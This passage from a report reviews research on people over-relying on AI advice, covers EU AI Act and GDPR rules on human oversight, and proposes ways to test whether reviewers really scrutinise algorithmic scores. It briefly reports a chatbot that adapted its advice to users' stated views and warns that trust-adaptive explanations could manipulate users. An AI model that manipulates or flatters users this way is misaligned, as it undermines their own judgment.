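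Requiring people to give a first answer protects them mainly if they keep it for good reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants, who had rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each additional point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 2 would have about a 25 percent chance at 4. The analysis controlled for whether the AI was right, so confident people also resisted good advice. A required first answer may therefore do harm when users are confidently wrong.

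Raising the stakes does not reliably help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but were not significantly better at judging when to rely on the AI, and if anything they followed its errors more. Payment helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but only when combined with feedback.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to match the safeguard to the user's level of trust in the AI. Members of the public answered 30 science questions each, and doctors diagnosed 30 patients. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent when it was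 higher.

In the adjusted version, people with trust below 5 saw an explanation that supported the AI's answer, and people with trust above 8 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. The table shows results for science questions with a small language model, Llama 3.1, only for cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed.

| Outcome | Ordinary version | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
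| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Unlike most of the alternatives, this safeguard reduced both kinds of mistake. Always showing the supporting explanations worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy. A compulsory ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. The groups were small, with 30 people in each version of the language model test.

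The method is hard to use outside a laboratory. People have to report their trust after every question, and when the researchers tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only about 0.5. Also, high trust may be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the user. A system that shows or hides arguments depending on how much someone trusts it could easily manipulate them, so Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that it tracks their trust.

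### Matching the safeguard to the question

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with right answers. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), most strategies against over-reliance concern decisions in which users must tell correct choices from incorrect ones. Blanchard and colleagues found no study comparing how users scrutinize different kinds of content. The case for using different safeguards for quantitative questions and value judgments is therefore largely an inference from how people go wrong with each.

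| Output | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Range and error rate on similar questions | Mostly inferred, though researchers have tested confidence levels and descriptions of typical failures |
| Number | Recalculation by someone able to do it | Inferred |
| Value judgment | User's own view first | Tested only on questions with right answers |
| Value judgment | Several options with reasons | Inferred, though counter-arguments helped on factual questions |
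| Value judgment | No single verdict | Inferred from the influence of verdicts without reasons |
| Score with a recommendation | Threshold shown apart from the prediction | Inferred |

When an AI system gives a number, the main risk is that users overestimate its accuracy or miss a mistake. Reporting a range addresses the first problem. Suppose a system's sales forecasts have unbiased, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10. Instead of "73.4", it could report "63 to 83" and add that about two thirds of actual results fall in such a range. A manager who knows the typical error of their own forecasts could then work out how much weight to give the system's.

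The range has to come from the system's record on similar questions, because a language model can invent a range as easily as an exact figure. Giving a range also doesn't stop people from underweighting considerations that have no number, since quantification fixation persists with ranges.

Recalculation addresses the second problem. For the 20,000 dollar loan, a chatbot could state the monthly payment of 386.66 dollars and the number of payments, 60. A user could then multiply them to catch an error in the total, and compare the inputs with the contract to catch a wrong interest rate. Someone who cannot do this should ask a person who can, or use the lender's calculator. Asking the same chatbot again is a weak check, since it may repeat its error. The experiment with the jars suggests that organisations should not make everyone finish every calculation, so they should save this check for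 figures with serious consequences.

A range makes no sense for a value judgment. If a chatbot says "Report your friend, with 80 percent confidence," the user can't tell whether the 80 percent concerns the facts, the profession's rules or the importance of loyalty. The risk with value judgments is that a verdict replaces the user's own weighing of reasons. This seems to have happened in the bridge experiment, where a recommendation without reasons influenced participants as much as one with reasons. A chatbot could instead set out the case for reporting the friend, for urging the friend to confess and for staying silent, say which facts would strengthen each case, and leave the choice to the user.

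Presenting both sides has some indirect support. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced unwarranted reliance on factual questions by showing trusting users reasons against the AI's answer, and most of the cadets who had followed one moral recommendation changed their answers again after hearing the opposite one. *Is That Clear?* also cites research in which questions that prompted users to reason about a chatbot's answers helped them notice flawed claims. But the order of the options or the quality of the arguments can slant a list, and a person who must decide today may reasonably want a recommendation.

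Stating one's own view first is unlikely to be enough on moral questions. Participants in the second study by Landes and colleagues answered first and still shifted their answers considerably after the advice. A chatbot that knows the user's view may also adapt to it, a problem that factual experiments do not reveal. The chatbot that Maier and colleagues tested did this with planned donations. Users would probably do better to write their view down privately and let the chatbot lay out the options before they share it.

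A safeguard for value questions also needs a different test, because there is no answer key. Researchers could randomly assign people to see one of two opposite verdicts, as in the bridge experiment, with and without the safeguard. If the safeguard works, the verdict people see should affect their judgments less. Relevant new facts, such as a rule that protects people who report cheating, should still change their minds as much as they would without the safeguard.

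Risk scores need safeguards for both the prediction and the value judgment behind the recommendation. A judge might see that 30 in 100 people with a given score missed court or were arrested again, along with the margin of error. Separately, the judge would see that the county recommends detention above 20 in 100 because it considers a wrong release four times as bad as a needless detention. The judge could then dispute the prediction, the threshold or both, and record which.

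No experiment covered here has tested such a display. Green and Chen's results suggest that it would not fully solve the problem, since their participants saw a percentage without any recommendation and still changed how much weight they gave to risk. Stating the threshold might counteract this by reminding people of the trade-off, or it might make the official ratio look like another measurement.

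### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A related article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

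High-risk uses include systems that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants, decide on public benefits or help judges apply the law. They also include police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, although a simple points formula may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. A general chatbot that advises someone about a friend is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 14 does not cover most private moral advice. Article 50 requires that people know when they are talking to an AI, but judging by the experiments on moral advice, knowing this does little to reduce the AI's influence.

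Article 14's duty of human oversight does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an official timeline updated in October 2026, a May 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duty of human oversight is unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendment mostly bought time.

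The experiments suggest that the value of Article 14 will depend on how developers comply. A paragraph about automation bias in the manual would resemble the general warnings that have had weak effects. There is better evidence for telling overseers about the cases in which a system tends to fail. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article also forbids, with some exceptions, acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

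Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

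In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, which is that an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. The agency told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

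The Court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain the score. They left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

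Under the ruling, a score's effect in practice matters more than who signs the decision. This fits the evidence that officials can adopt a system's value choices without noticing, but the ruling doesn't specify how much influence counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement alone can't settle that question. The ruling also doesn't directly govern police scores such as VioGén's, because police work falls under a separate EU directive, which contains a similar rule.

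### When human review is a formality

Both laws rely on a person to correct the system, and critics object that this person may only approve its output. An employee with hundreds of files, no access to the underlying data and a manager who questions every departure from the score can meet the requirement on paper without protecting anyone. Human review may even make matters worse if it lets the developer blame the reviewer, who can in turn blame the system. The EU's data protection authorities accept part of this objection, and their guidelines on Article 22 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

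A reviewer can have formal authority to override an algorithm, and use it often, without using it well. Most of the American bail judges overrode their algorithm often and made worse predictions than it did. An organisation can learn more by adding files with known errors to a reviewer's work than by counting overrides, as long as it removes those files before anyone acts on the results.

| | Sound scores overridden | Faulty scores overridden | All overrides |
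|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 48 of 950 (5%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 5.1% |
| Second reviewer | 48 of 950 (5%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 7.8% |

The overall rates look similar, but the first reviewer does little better than someone who overrides scores at random, while the second catches most of the errors. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues fell between the two. They rejected about 65 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted their correct answers, and 36 percent of the right advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

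For a random sample of cases, an organisation can also ask reviewers to record a decision before they see the score. This shows how often the score changes their minds, and would give a court some evidence of whether a lender draws strongly on a credit score. Reviewers need more time because they have to judge those cases twice.

Planted errors test only how a reviewer handles the factual part of a decision. To test whether the reviewer also makes value judgments, an organisation could present files with the same predicted risk but different circumstances, such as one where the defendant is the only carer for a disabled parent. If the decision never changes, the reviewer is probably applying the tool's threshold. The organisation could also vary the recommendation in test files while keeping the prediction and the facts the same. A reviewer whose decisions follow the recommendation is deferring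 to whoever set the threshold, even if they sign every file and write a paragraph of reasons.
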